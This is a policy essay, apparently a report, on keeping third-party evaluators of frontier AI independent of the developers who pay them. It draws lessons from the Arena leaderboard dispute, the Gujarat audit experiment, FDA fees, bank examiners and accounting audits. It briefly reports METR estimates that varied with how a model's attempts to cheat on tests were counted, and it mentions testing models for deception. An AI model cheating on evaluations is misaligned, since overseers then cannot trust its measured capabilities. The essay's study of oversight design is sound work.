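Arena's users contribute votes instead of money. In *$100M in eight months*, its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, thanked them for helping to sustain "a free and independent platform". *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led a $200 million funding round in October that valued the company at $3.1 billion. Lightspeed has also invested in Anthropic, and Khosla in OpenAI, which complicates Arena's claim to independence.

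Developers' money arguably does less harm here than in credit rating. Angelopoulos says Arena competes "for the same dollar" as companies that supply human feedback for training models. A lab that wants to improve its model needs accurate feedback, so Arena gains little by privately giving it flattering results. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-5 on the site under the codename "summit" before releasing it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

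The public ranking is more exposed, because developers routinely quote it when they launch models. Readers who lost confidence in it would also have few alternatives. The Next Web reports that Arena's last direct competitor, Yupp, closed in March 2026 after raising $33 million. In Nakamura and Dieckmann's model, the threat of losing clients to a rival keeps a monitor honest, but Arena's readers aren't its clients and it has hardly any rivals.

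### The dispute over private testing

The best-known criticism of the ranking came in April 2025, five months before the company launched its paid service, so evaluation fees can't have caused the problems it describes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from about 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that a few developers, notably Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, had tested many variants privately and could withhold unwelcome scores. The 27 Meta variants mentioned earlier all appeared within a single month.

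Singh and colleagues also found large differences in how much data developers received. Each comparison gives a developer a real user's question and a verdict on the answer, both of which it can use for training. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) got 29.7% between them. In their experiments, raising this data's share of the training mix from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

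LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It points out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the result doesn't show how far a model would climb in the live ranking. That is a fair objection to the number, but the concern remains that developers with more data can tune their models to Arena's voters.

The two sides were furthest apart on private testing. LMArena said the paper's claim of a boost of 100 points or more came from a simulation in which the critics had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to zero as new votes came in. Arena's scores work like chess ratings, so a model with an 11-point lead should win about 51.6% of votes against its rival, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%. If LMArena is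 right, a lucky choice of variant changes the ranking only of models with nearly equal scores.

In its first response, LMArena said it published scores only for models that developers released. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought this missed the most interesting point. Hiding the other variants' scores encourages developers to game the ranking and deprives the public of a useful signal of how good their models generally are. New votes can correct a lucky score, but readers still learn nothing about the variants a developer chose not to release.

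Other disagreements were smaller than they looked. LMArena complained that the critics put open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. But Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

LMArena also denied favouring large labs, saying that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, an AI developer, and they write that the company had done no private testing before they used such testing to study its effect. The nine models may therefore mostly reflect their experiment. Cohere also had a stake in the argument, since its models compete in the ranking and the study began after one of them seemed to appear in too few comparisons.

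LMArena planned that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, the released model's score would be provisional until it had collected 2,000 new votes. It also planned to mark retired models. Its plans did not include the critics' first recommendation, which was to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants. That rule would probably cost the company more now than in 2025, because it would give developers less reason to test unfinished models on Arena, and helping developers assess their models has become the company's business.

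## Collecting developers' money without letting them choose the evaluator

AI developers can afford to pay for evaluation, and their money could cover tests of catastrophic risk that no customer would order. But a developer that pays an evaluator directly usually also chooses it. Pooled payment is meant to prevent this by having a body that no developer controls collect money from all developers and pay the evaluators. Stanciuc noted that even Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding to paying Accenture itself.

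Any such arrangement has to settle four things:

- who contributes the money
- who sets the amount
- who picks the evaluator
- who checks the evaluator's work

A developer can lose control over paying its evaluator but still choose the evaluator or negotiate the fee. Suppose six developers contribute to a fund that pays the evaluators, but each developer still picks its own. An evaluator gets paid only if a developer picks it, so it still gains by being lenient. If the fund picks the evaluator but the developer negotiates the fee, the developer can offer too little to pay for proper tests. If the fund picks the evaluator and sets the fee but nobody checks the work, the evaluator can take the money and do very little.

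### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these arrangements comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that farmers took the state government to court in 1995 for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. (3ie funds studies of development programmes, including this one.) The Gujarat High Court then ordered highly polluting plants to have regular outside audits.

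Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. On paper, an audit firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the safeguards did not work. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although proper sampling and laboratory work at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. At those prices, auditors were probably making up many of their readings.

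Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 plants to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued as before. The new rules had four parts:

- **Assignment:** The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and each plant had to use the auditor it was given.
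- **Payment:** Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, whatever they reported.
- **Rechecks:** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- **Accuracy pay:** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the rechecks got 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000, so the average was still 45,000.

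Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of the plants still under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the legal limit | 83% | 68% |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |
| How far auditors' readings fell below the rechecks, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

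Under the old rules, a suspicious number of readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules, so the rules worked by changing how firms reported, not just by attracting more honest firms.

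The higher fee probably did not make auditors more honest by increasing their profits, either. They received about 21,000 rupees more per audit than under the old rules, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that doing the work properly cost an extra 26,000.

Plants responded to the more truthful reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network that ran the experiment, reports a 28% reduction. Part of the reduction came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

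Most of the improvement was in waste water, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits the way the board punished violations. It threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants cleaned up where they expected the board to act on a bad report. An AI evaluator's report would similarly need a regulator, insurer or buyer willing to act on it.

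Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, though they called these numbers far from definitive.

### What the experiment leaves unknown

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a bundle, because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much each change contributed, or whether a cheaper version would have worked.

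Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other plants, just when accuracy pay began. That suggests the pay mattered, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing, so something else could have changed at the same time. There was also tentative evidence that the rechecks mattered. Auditors who had recently been rechecked at a plant under the old rules became more accurate at such plants, perhaps because they realised they might be checked there too.

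Duflo and colleagues also had reasons to think that the parts depended on each other. For example, if plants had kept the right to hire their auditors, the auditors would still have wanted a reputation for leniency, despite some risk of a recheck.

The experiment tested who should pick and check the auditors, but the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the plants were not paying for their own audits. It therefore did not test what happens when the evaluated companies supply the money and try to influence the people who spend it, which matters a great deal for AI. Two years may also have been too short for auditors and the colleges that checked them to start colluding.

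In 2015, after waiting three years for the court's approval, Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors and fixed fees paid by plants across the state. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, so neither officials nor auditors can influence the choice.

But the board left out the rechecks. 3ie found that in 2019 board officials were still examining the audit reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. The officials didn't explain why, but 3ie suggested that the reason might be a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. An auditor who receives a fixed fee and expects no recheck can again save money by inventing readings. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for the version that Gujarat adopted.

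Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar systems but made no changes. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment and put audit fees under central government guidelines. But they also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company behind the project) among an auditor's tasks, which seems hard to reconcile with random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

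### Drug companies' fees and the FDA's deadlines

Several American regulators get some or all of their funding from the industries they oversee. Their experience offers evidence on the question that the Gujarat experiment did not address.

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that help fund reviews of new drugs by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company can't choose its reviewers or take its application to a rival agency. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry, including how quickly it will review applications.

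The FDA promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, though no law required it to meet those deadlines. These goals made reviews much faster. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

The article also describes a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues. It found that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs that took longer to review. If the reason were that risky drugs take longer to review and so tend to reach the deadline, the drugs approved after the deadline should have had the most problems. The FDA did not accept the findings, and Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?*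 reported that the agency was preparing a rebuttal.

If Carpenter and colleagues were right, the harm came from the conditions attached to the industry's money. A general promise of faster reviews helped every company, so none had to bribe a reviewer or ask for a favourable decision. The companies could also defend the promise in public, since patients benefit when good drugs arrive sooner.

AI developers would have an even stronger interest in deadlines. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading labs release a new model about every two months. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks. If developers persuaded a fund to promise every report within 30 days, evaluators would have to drop the slowest tests, regardless of what those tests might have found.

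### Bank examiners who take turns

American banks also pay for much of their own supervision. State banking departments rely largely on fees from the banks they oversee. The federal agencies that share this work have other sources of money, such as the interest the Federal Reserve earns on its investments and the insurance premiums the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) collects from banks.

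Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months, and the bank doesn't choose who comes next. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare how state and federal examiners rated the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Ratings run from 1 for the soundest banks to 5 for the weakest, and both kinds of examiner are supposed to apply the same standards.

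Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners then partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. The difference was largest in ratings of management, which leave the most room for judgment. After federal examinations, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital, so the stricter ratings seem to have changed their behaviour.

In states where regulators were most lenient, more banks failed and fewer repaid the government money they received during the financial crisis. A larger gap between a bank's state and federal ratings also predicted serious trouble at that bank later.

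Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether the fees made state examiners more lenient. They found that state examiners were more lenient where local unemployment was high, apparently because the examiners worried about the local economy. Departments with less money and fewer skilled staff were also more lenient. The data did not support the theory that examiners went easy on banks that might later hire them.

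An evaluator can be lenient even if the developer didn't choose it, for example because the government that appointed it wants the country's AI industry to grow. Rotating evaluators can help expose this leniency. If two evaluators take turns assessing the same developer and one consistently finds fewer problems, outsiders have a reason to look into that evaluator's work.

Banks can choose their supervisor in one way, by changing the type of charter they hold. JPMorgan Chase switched its main bank from a national charter to a state one and back during the period studied. A supervisor funded by fees loses income when a large bank leaves.

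Washington Mutual, a savings bank with $300 billion in assets, supplied more than a tenth of the revenue of its main supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, according to a Senate investigation. The bank collapsed in 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history. Congressional investigators blamed the collapse largely on delays in forcing the bank to fix its problems, and blamed those delays on inconsistent oversight by the office and the FDIC. The FDIC had different incentives because it insured the deposits, and the failure would have used up its entire insurance fund if another bank had not taken over Washington Mutual's assets.

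### A levy for checking auditors

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, to oversee the firms that audit American public companies. The board decides which firms may do these audits, inspects samples of their work and can fine them.

The board's money comes from a compulsory levy on public companies and securities brokers and dealers. Kalkar and colleagues explain that those who don't pay face legal action, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves the board's budget and fees. Because the levy reaches thousands of companies, no single company can do the board much harm by objecting to its share.

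However, the levy pays only for checking the auditors, and each company still hires and pays the firm that audits its accounts. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the SEC told Congress that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but the law did not include this requirement. By contrast, Gujarat's 2015 reform provided for independent assignment of auditors but not for independent checks on their work.

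### The plan to assign credit raters

After structured credit ratings failed, Congress came closer to taking the choice of evaluator away from the party being evaluated. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican. Issuers would still have paid, but a new board overseen by the SEC would have chosen which agency gave each new structured product its first rating.

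An issuer could have bought a second rating from an agency of its choice. That would have left some room to shop for a favorable rating, but investors could have compared the second rating with the assigned one.

The final Dodd-Frank Act replaced the amendment with a study and gave the SEC the power to create an assignment system later. SEC staff published the study in December 2012, and the SEC held a public discussion in 2013 but never set up the system. One worry was that rating agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve their ratings. Nobody has been able to test that worry, or the plan's benefits, in the ratings market.

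### What AI laws require so far

American lawmakers have recently taken up a related idea, independent verification organisations. These are licensed bodies of experts that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues surveyed the laws and bills on them as of October 2026.

| Measure | Status | Must developers have an evaluation? | Who approves evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
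| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | No | State attorney general |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | No; orders a study of the idea | Nobody yet |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | No; voluntary pilot | The state, which may select up to five |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Proposes audits twice a year | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body |
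| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, yearly from 2028 for large frontier developers | No authority named |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Yes, twice a year for very large frontier developers | Department of Commerce |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No | Government Operations Agency |

These measures mostly determine who may evaluate. Approval keeps out incompetent organisations, but a developer that can choose from five approved evaluators can still choose the most lenient. Connecticut's pilot gives companies an extra reason to do so, because a successful verification can help them in civil lawsuits.

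Illinois comes closest to addressing how auditors are funded, since it requires them to be "financially independent" of frontier companies. An auditor with no shares in a developer might count as independent even if the developer paid for the audit, but a stricter reading would require someone else to pay. A levy would be one way to do that, but it would need further legislation.

### A compulsory fund for AI evaluation

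Kalkar and colleagues' own plan, from November 2026, makes all four decisions explicit. The law would require AI companies to pay into a fund in advance, with fees based on the size and complexity of the evaluations they needed. Frontier developers would pay first, and companies that use AI would join later. A publicly accountable body would approve the fees and the budget.

The fund's administrator would choose the evaluators through a committee whose members served fixed terms. Each bid would set out the evaluator's methods and the access it needed. The committee would reject inadequate bids before comparing prices. If several evaluators qualified, it would divide the work among them by rotation or open competition. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not propose its own choice.

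The fund would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages of the work, and would not pay them more for a favourable result or for finding more faults. A separate oversight body would decide which organisations could bid and would inspect their work, choosing some evaluations at random and others because the stakes were high or someone had complained. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto its use.

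The next table compares the plan with the earlier arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who contributes | Who sets the amount | Who picks the evaluator | Who checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | Plant and auditor | The plant | The regulator, in theory |
| Gujarat, experiment | The study's funders | The researchers | A lottery | Engineering colleges |
| Gujarat since 2015 | The plant | Fixed in advance | Software, at random | Officials, who read the reports |
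| US company audits | The company | Company and auditor | The company | The PCAOB, which a levy funds |
| Kalkar and colleagues' fund | AI companies, by law | A public body approves the fees | A committee | An oversight body |

The plan keeps the Gujarat experiment's central pool and outside checks, but replaces the lottery and flat fee with a committee that chooses among priced bids. It also rightly leaves out pay for accuracy. Two people who measure the same waste water properly should get similar numbers, but METR's estimates of one model's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat. If a fund paid evaluators for agreeing with a second opinion, an honest evaluator with an unusual but correct view would lose money. A fairer recheck would establish whether the evaluator had run its tests and recorded the results correctly.

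Money doesn't guarantee access, either. Gujarat's auditors needed samples from a pipe and a chimney, while AI evaluators may need unreleased models and private records. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an arbitration authority make binding decisions when a developer refuses an evaluator's request. They would also let an evaluator formally conclude that it had too little evidence, so that a developer could not pass by withholding information. India's 2025 rules let auditors enter premises and take samples when the government has assigned the audit, a power that a voluntary fund could not give AI evaluators.

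### When three developers supply most of the money

The PCAOB can spread its levy over thousands of companies, but an AI fund would have only a few payers. Suppose six developers pay a total of $100 million a year in proportion to their revenue. If the three largest pay $35 million, $25 million and $20 million, they supply 80% of the money.

The table shows what would happen if some of them stopped paying.

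| Type of fund | The largest developer stops paying | The three largest stop paying |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | Loses 35% of its income | Loses 80% |
| No reserve, but the government pays half the budget | Loses 17.5% | Loses 40% |
| A reserve equal to one year's spending | Can continue in full for about 34 months | Can continue in full for 15 months |

In a voluntary fund with no reserve, the three largest developers could end most of the evaluations by leaving together. They might not need to threaten this openly, because the fund's managers could work out the effect themselves. A legal duty to pay makes leaving much harder, though a developer could still withhold its money while challenging the levy in court. A reserve lets evaluations continue during the case.

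The fund could instead cap each developer's share. With a cap of 20%, the three largest would pay $60 million between them, and the three smallest would pay $40 million, twice as much as before. A cap of 15% would not work, because the six developers could then pay no more than $90 million of the $100 million needed.

Even so, an individual evaluator would be much safer with the fund than with direct payment. Under the capture inequality, an evaluator that gets 35% of its income from one developer profits from shading a report if the chance of exposure is below 35%. With a fund, that developer could cut off the evaluator's income only by persuading the committee to stop giving it work. If a critical report made the committee 5 percentage points more likely to do so, and the evaluator depended entirely on the fund, shading would pay only if the chance of exposure was below 5%. Developers would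 still have some influence, depending on how well the committee resisted them.

### Lobbying over the budget

Developers that could no longer choose their evaluators could still lobby for a weaker fund. If the companies in the example persuaded lawmakers to cut the levy by a quarter, the three largest would together save $20 million a year. That is a small sum for a frontier developer, but avoiding a quarter of the evaluations might be worth far more.

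Lawmakers could make this harder by writing a formula for the levy into the law, so that the fund didn't have to negotiate its budget every year. But a fund with a guaranteed income has less reason to avoid waste. Kalkar and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine its accounts each year and publish the results.

A formula would not stop developers from lobbying over how the fund worked. The FDA's experience suggests watching for reasonable-sounding requests for things like faster reports or a narrower list of tests. The fund could publish each request and its answer, and it could let evaluators miss a deadline if they explained why.

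### Too few experts for a lottery

Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because the auditors did standard work. 42 audit firms were active in the experiment's first year, and any of them could measure the same list of pollutants. Few organisations can test whether a frontier model is deceptive or can help someone make biological weapons, and random assignment might pick one that is unsuited to the test.

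The fund could identify the evaluators qualified for a particular job and choose among them at random. But if only three of 12 approved organisations can do the job, and one of those has a conflict of interest, the fund would be choosing between two, and a developer could try to please both in advance. If only one is qualified, the choice can't be random. Kalkar and colleagues propose spending part of the fund on training and new evaluators, which would help, though not quickly.

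Evaluators also need time to learn how a company works. If this takes up six weeks of a 12-week yearly evaluation, keeping the same evaluator for three years would cut the share of time spent learning from a half to a sixth, provided it had to learn only once. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for this reason. But evaluators may grow close to the people they evaluate, so the fund would need to limit how long they stay, as Gujarat did.

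Some of the best evaluators might also refuse the fund's money. METR takes no money from AI companies and would have to decide whether money from a levy on them was different. It already accepts public money from the European AI Office, and a compulsory levy that a public body collects and spends is close to a tax.

### Developers that refuse to join

A voluntary fund brings back the free-rider problem, since a developer that doesn't contribute may still benefit from greater public trust in AI. The developer with the most problems to hide also has the strongest reason not to contribute.

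Voluntary schemes can work for a time. Clothing brands that sign the International Accord, an agreement on factory safety, fund it through sliding-scale fees. Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board relies on Meta for further payments, so the company's influence returns as the money runs out.

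If governments and insurers accepted only models that the fund had evaluated, developers that refused to pay would lose sales. A law requiring developers to pay would be more reliable, at least for companies that sell in the country that passes it. That country would have difficulty collecting from a foreign developer that let anyone download its models for free. The fund could still use other developers' money to test such a model, since evaluators could download it without permission, but they would not see how the developer had trained it.

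### Dependence on the government of the day

A compulsory fund moves power from developers to the government, which may have its own reasons to want reassuring reports. It may hope that AI will create jobs, want the models for its armed forces, or be close to a particular company. It could also use the fund to harass a developer it dislikes.

India's audit rules give the government a lot of control over auditors. Auditors must follow any directions from the central government. It can dismiss the agency that oversees them before the agency's term ends, and if an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's report prevails. These powers may be useful when an auditor is corrupt, but they leave an honest auditor with little protection if the findings embarrass the government.

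Kalkar and colleagues suggest that shielding the oversight body from political changes and government funding limits may be wise, and note that it need not be part of the government. The PCAOB, for example, is legally a private nonprofit. But the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget, so a determined government can still change its direction. Kalkar and colleagues would also place the fund's administrator under the oversight body, though with separate governance. A government that gained control of the oversight body could then influence both which evaluators were approved and which ones got work.

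For this reason, a levy should not become the only source of money for evaluation. Evaluators funded by donations or user fees could make levy-funded evaluators more careful, as Egan-Jones seems to have done with S&P, as long as developers also had to give them enough access to challenge levy-funded findings.

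## Independence rules for evaluators that developers pay directly

A compulsory fund needs a law and a new public body, but a developer can sign a contract with an evaluator at any time. If its terms could protect the evaluator from the developer, there would be less reason to wait for pooled payment.

### The case for letting developers pay

Companies already hire and pay the firms that audit their accounts. Brundage and colleagues note that companies also routinely show confidential information to product-testing laboratories and to penetration testers, who look for security holes by attacking a company's systems with its permission. The researchers think private AI auditors could work under similar terms, and they don't want to depend on governments alone for expertise and speed.

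Paying clients also let evaluation grow without a donor for every new project. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a joint service from the AICPA (an accountants' professional body) and the AI Underwriting Company. The service combines SOC 2, a standard examination of a company's controls, with technical tests of AI agents, including new tests every quarter. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she has a stake in this business growing, but accountancy does have many people who know how to examine a company's controls.

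Developers can also give evaluators access that nobody else can. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It therefore lets evaluators see such material and report their conclusions. In October 2026 it was working with METR, Accenture and SecureBio, and in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

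However, METR gets access without charging for its work. The need for access is a good reason to make agreements with developers, but a weaker reason to take their money.

### What three texts require

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations, in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. In September 2026, the Forum followed it with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which sets out five conditions for embedded evaluators. The table compares the main independence rules in both documents with those that Brundage and colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The AEF-1 entries come from clauses that Bak-Coleman quotes or describes in his criticism of the standard.

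| | AEF-1 | Open letter | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | No frontier AI company owns or governs the evaluator | Auditors are free from commercial and political influence |
| Money | The evaluator discloses conflicts of interest, including equity stakes | No payment depends on findings, and the evaluator has no other significant business with frontier companies | Auditors disclose financial relationships, and standard terms stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor |
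| Staff | The evaluator states whether its staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor | The evaluator discloses and mitigates conflicts | Staff observe cooling-off periods when they move between industry and auditing, in either direction |

The letter forbids some relationships that an evaluator could otherwise simply disclose. It appeared on the same day as Anthropic's agreement with Accenture. That agreement seems to break the letter's condition about other business, because Accenture also earns money by helping clients adopt Claude. Anthropic's criteria, published four weeks later, say that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A very large consulting firm could meet those criteria and still fail the letter's conditions.

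Evaluators had a large part in writing all three texts. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) records that METR staff contributed to AEF-1, and Brundage's co-authors include people from METR, Transluce and Apollo Research. These evaluators know the work better than most outsiders, but they also have a reason to prefer rules that their own organisations can already meet.

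### Fixed fees and limits on one client's share

A fee that doesn't depend on findings removes the most direct reward for a favourable report, though the evaluator may still hope that one will win it another contract. This rule costs the developer nothing, and a reader can check it in the contract. But the developer can still get a reassuring report by narrowing the questions. Desai warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for approval of the whole system.

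Limiting the share of revenue an evaluator can get from one client makes that client's next contract less important to the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator gets 15% of its income from one developer and would lose all its income if it were caught shading a report. Under the capture inequality, it gains by shading a report to keep that developer's business only if the chance of exposure is below 15%.

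The international ethics code for accountants already requires extra safeguards when a firm gets more than 15% of its fees from one publicly important audit client for two years in a row. After five such years, the firm normally has to give up the audit.

The same limit would be hard on a small AI evaluator. If it had $10 million of other income, it could accept at most about $1.76 million from any one developer, which might not pay for a team to work inside the company for a year. For a consulting firm with $50 billion in revenue, a $200 million contract is only 0.4% of revenue. But the people who do the evaluation might work in a small division that could not survive without the contract, so the limit should apply to the division as well as to the whole firm.

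Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, looked for this kind of local dependence in financial auditing. They tested whether America's largest accounting firms were more lenient with clients that were important to the local office auditing them, and found no evidence that they were. The auditors were more cautious with larger clients, which Reynolds and Francis interpreted as an effort to protect the firms' reputations.

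That is encouraging, but large audit clients also expose auditors to a greater risk of lawsuits if their accounts are wrong. An AI evaluator that overlooks a danger may never be sued, particularly if the danger doesn't cause an accident for years.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows it to sell evaluations to developers but requires it to publicly disclose which ones were paid and what share of its revenue came from developers and their employees. Transluce had done no paid evaluations by November 2026. Disclosure lets readers discount a report from an evaluator that depends heavily on one company, but the evaluator still has the same reason to please that company.

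### Equity and other business

An evaluator that owns shares in a developer may lose money by publishing bad findings about it, even if its fee is fixed. A ban on owning shares removes this reason to withhold bad findings, and compliance is fairly easy to check. Transluce holds no equity in AI developers, and it recuses staff from evaluating any developer in which they, a spouse or a dependent have a significant financial interest.

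Some independence rules ban evaluators from doing other business with the companies they evaluate, which in many cases is worth more than the evaluation fee. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from selling it other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

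Research from that period doesn't clearly show that consulting income made audits worse. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) used fees that American companies had begun to disclose, and found that companies that bought relatively more non-audit services from their auditors showed more signs of manipulating their profits. But *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew, 2003) found that this result depended on how researchers measured the fees and the manipulation.

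*Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined a judgment closer to an AI evaluator's verdict, namely whether auditors of companies in financial distress warned that the company might not survive. Auditors that earned more from non-audit services were no less likely to give this warning.

In all of these studies, companies chose how much consulting to buy, so the studies can't establish what a ban would do. The case for a ban in AI rests more on the kind of work involved. Desai points out that an evaluator's objectivity is in doubt if it helped design the safeguards it is now assessing. A bad finding would then also be a criticism of its own work.

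### Staff who change sides

An assessor who wants to work for a developer has a personal motive to soften her reports on it. If doing so gets her a better-paid job, she benefits, while the evaluator she left suffers most of the damage if anyone finds out. Limits on the evaluator's revenue don't reduce this motive.

Cooling-off periods make an assessor wait before she can take a job with a developer she has assessed, which lowers the job's value as a reward. They also keep someone who has just left a developer from assessing decisions that she or her friends made there. The drawback is a smaller pool of assessors, because many people with the right skills have worked at the leading developers.

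Rotation is meant to limit the loyalty that can grow when the same people work together for years. In China, the partner who leads an audit must periodically hand it over to another partner. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, found that auditors corrected clients' draft accounts more often in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. One explanation is that the departing partner expects a successor to examine her work, and the successor brings a fresh view.

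Changing the whole audit firm is more expensive. Italy requires listed companies to do this every nine years, and Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) studied the effects in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* In the first year, new auditors worked roughly a sixth more hours than normal but charged roughly a sixth less. They later raised their fees by more than enough to recover the discount. The quality of companies' reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than it was later.

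For frontier AI, where qualified evaluators are scarce, this evidence favours changing the lead assessor more often than the evaluating organisation. A second evaluator could occasionally check the first one's work, so that the first would expect someone else to see its mistakes.

### Contracts that survive bad news

The AI Evaluator Forum letter calls for funding that gives evaluators confidence that they will still have money after an unflattering report. One way to provide this is a long contract that the developer can cancel only for proven misconduct. Without that exception, an evaluator caught slanting a report would keep its fees.

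In this invented example, an evaluator earns $2 million a year from a developer and $6 million a year from other sources. It plans five years ahead and would lose all of that income, $40 million, if it were exposed as biased. The table shows how its contract with the developer affects its incentive to soften a critical report.

| Contract with the developer | Fees at risk after a bad report | Shading pays if the chance of exposure is below |
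|---|---|---|
| The developer can cancel at any time | $10 million | 25% |
| Three more years guaranteed, then possible renewal | $4 million | 10% |
| One more year guaranteed, then possible renewal | $8 million | 20% |
| A fixed term with no renewal | Nothing | Never, as far as fees are concerned |

A guarantee therefore protects the evaluator least when renewal is near. A developer that expects a difficult year could time a major release for the end of the contract. A single non-renewable term avoids this, but the evaluator's knowledge of the company goes to waste when the term ends. The evaluator also has less reason to work hard, since it gets the same fee for a careless report and can't win another contract with a good one.

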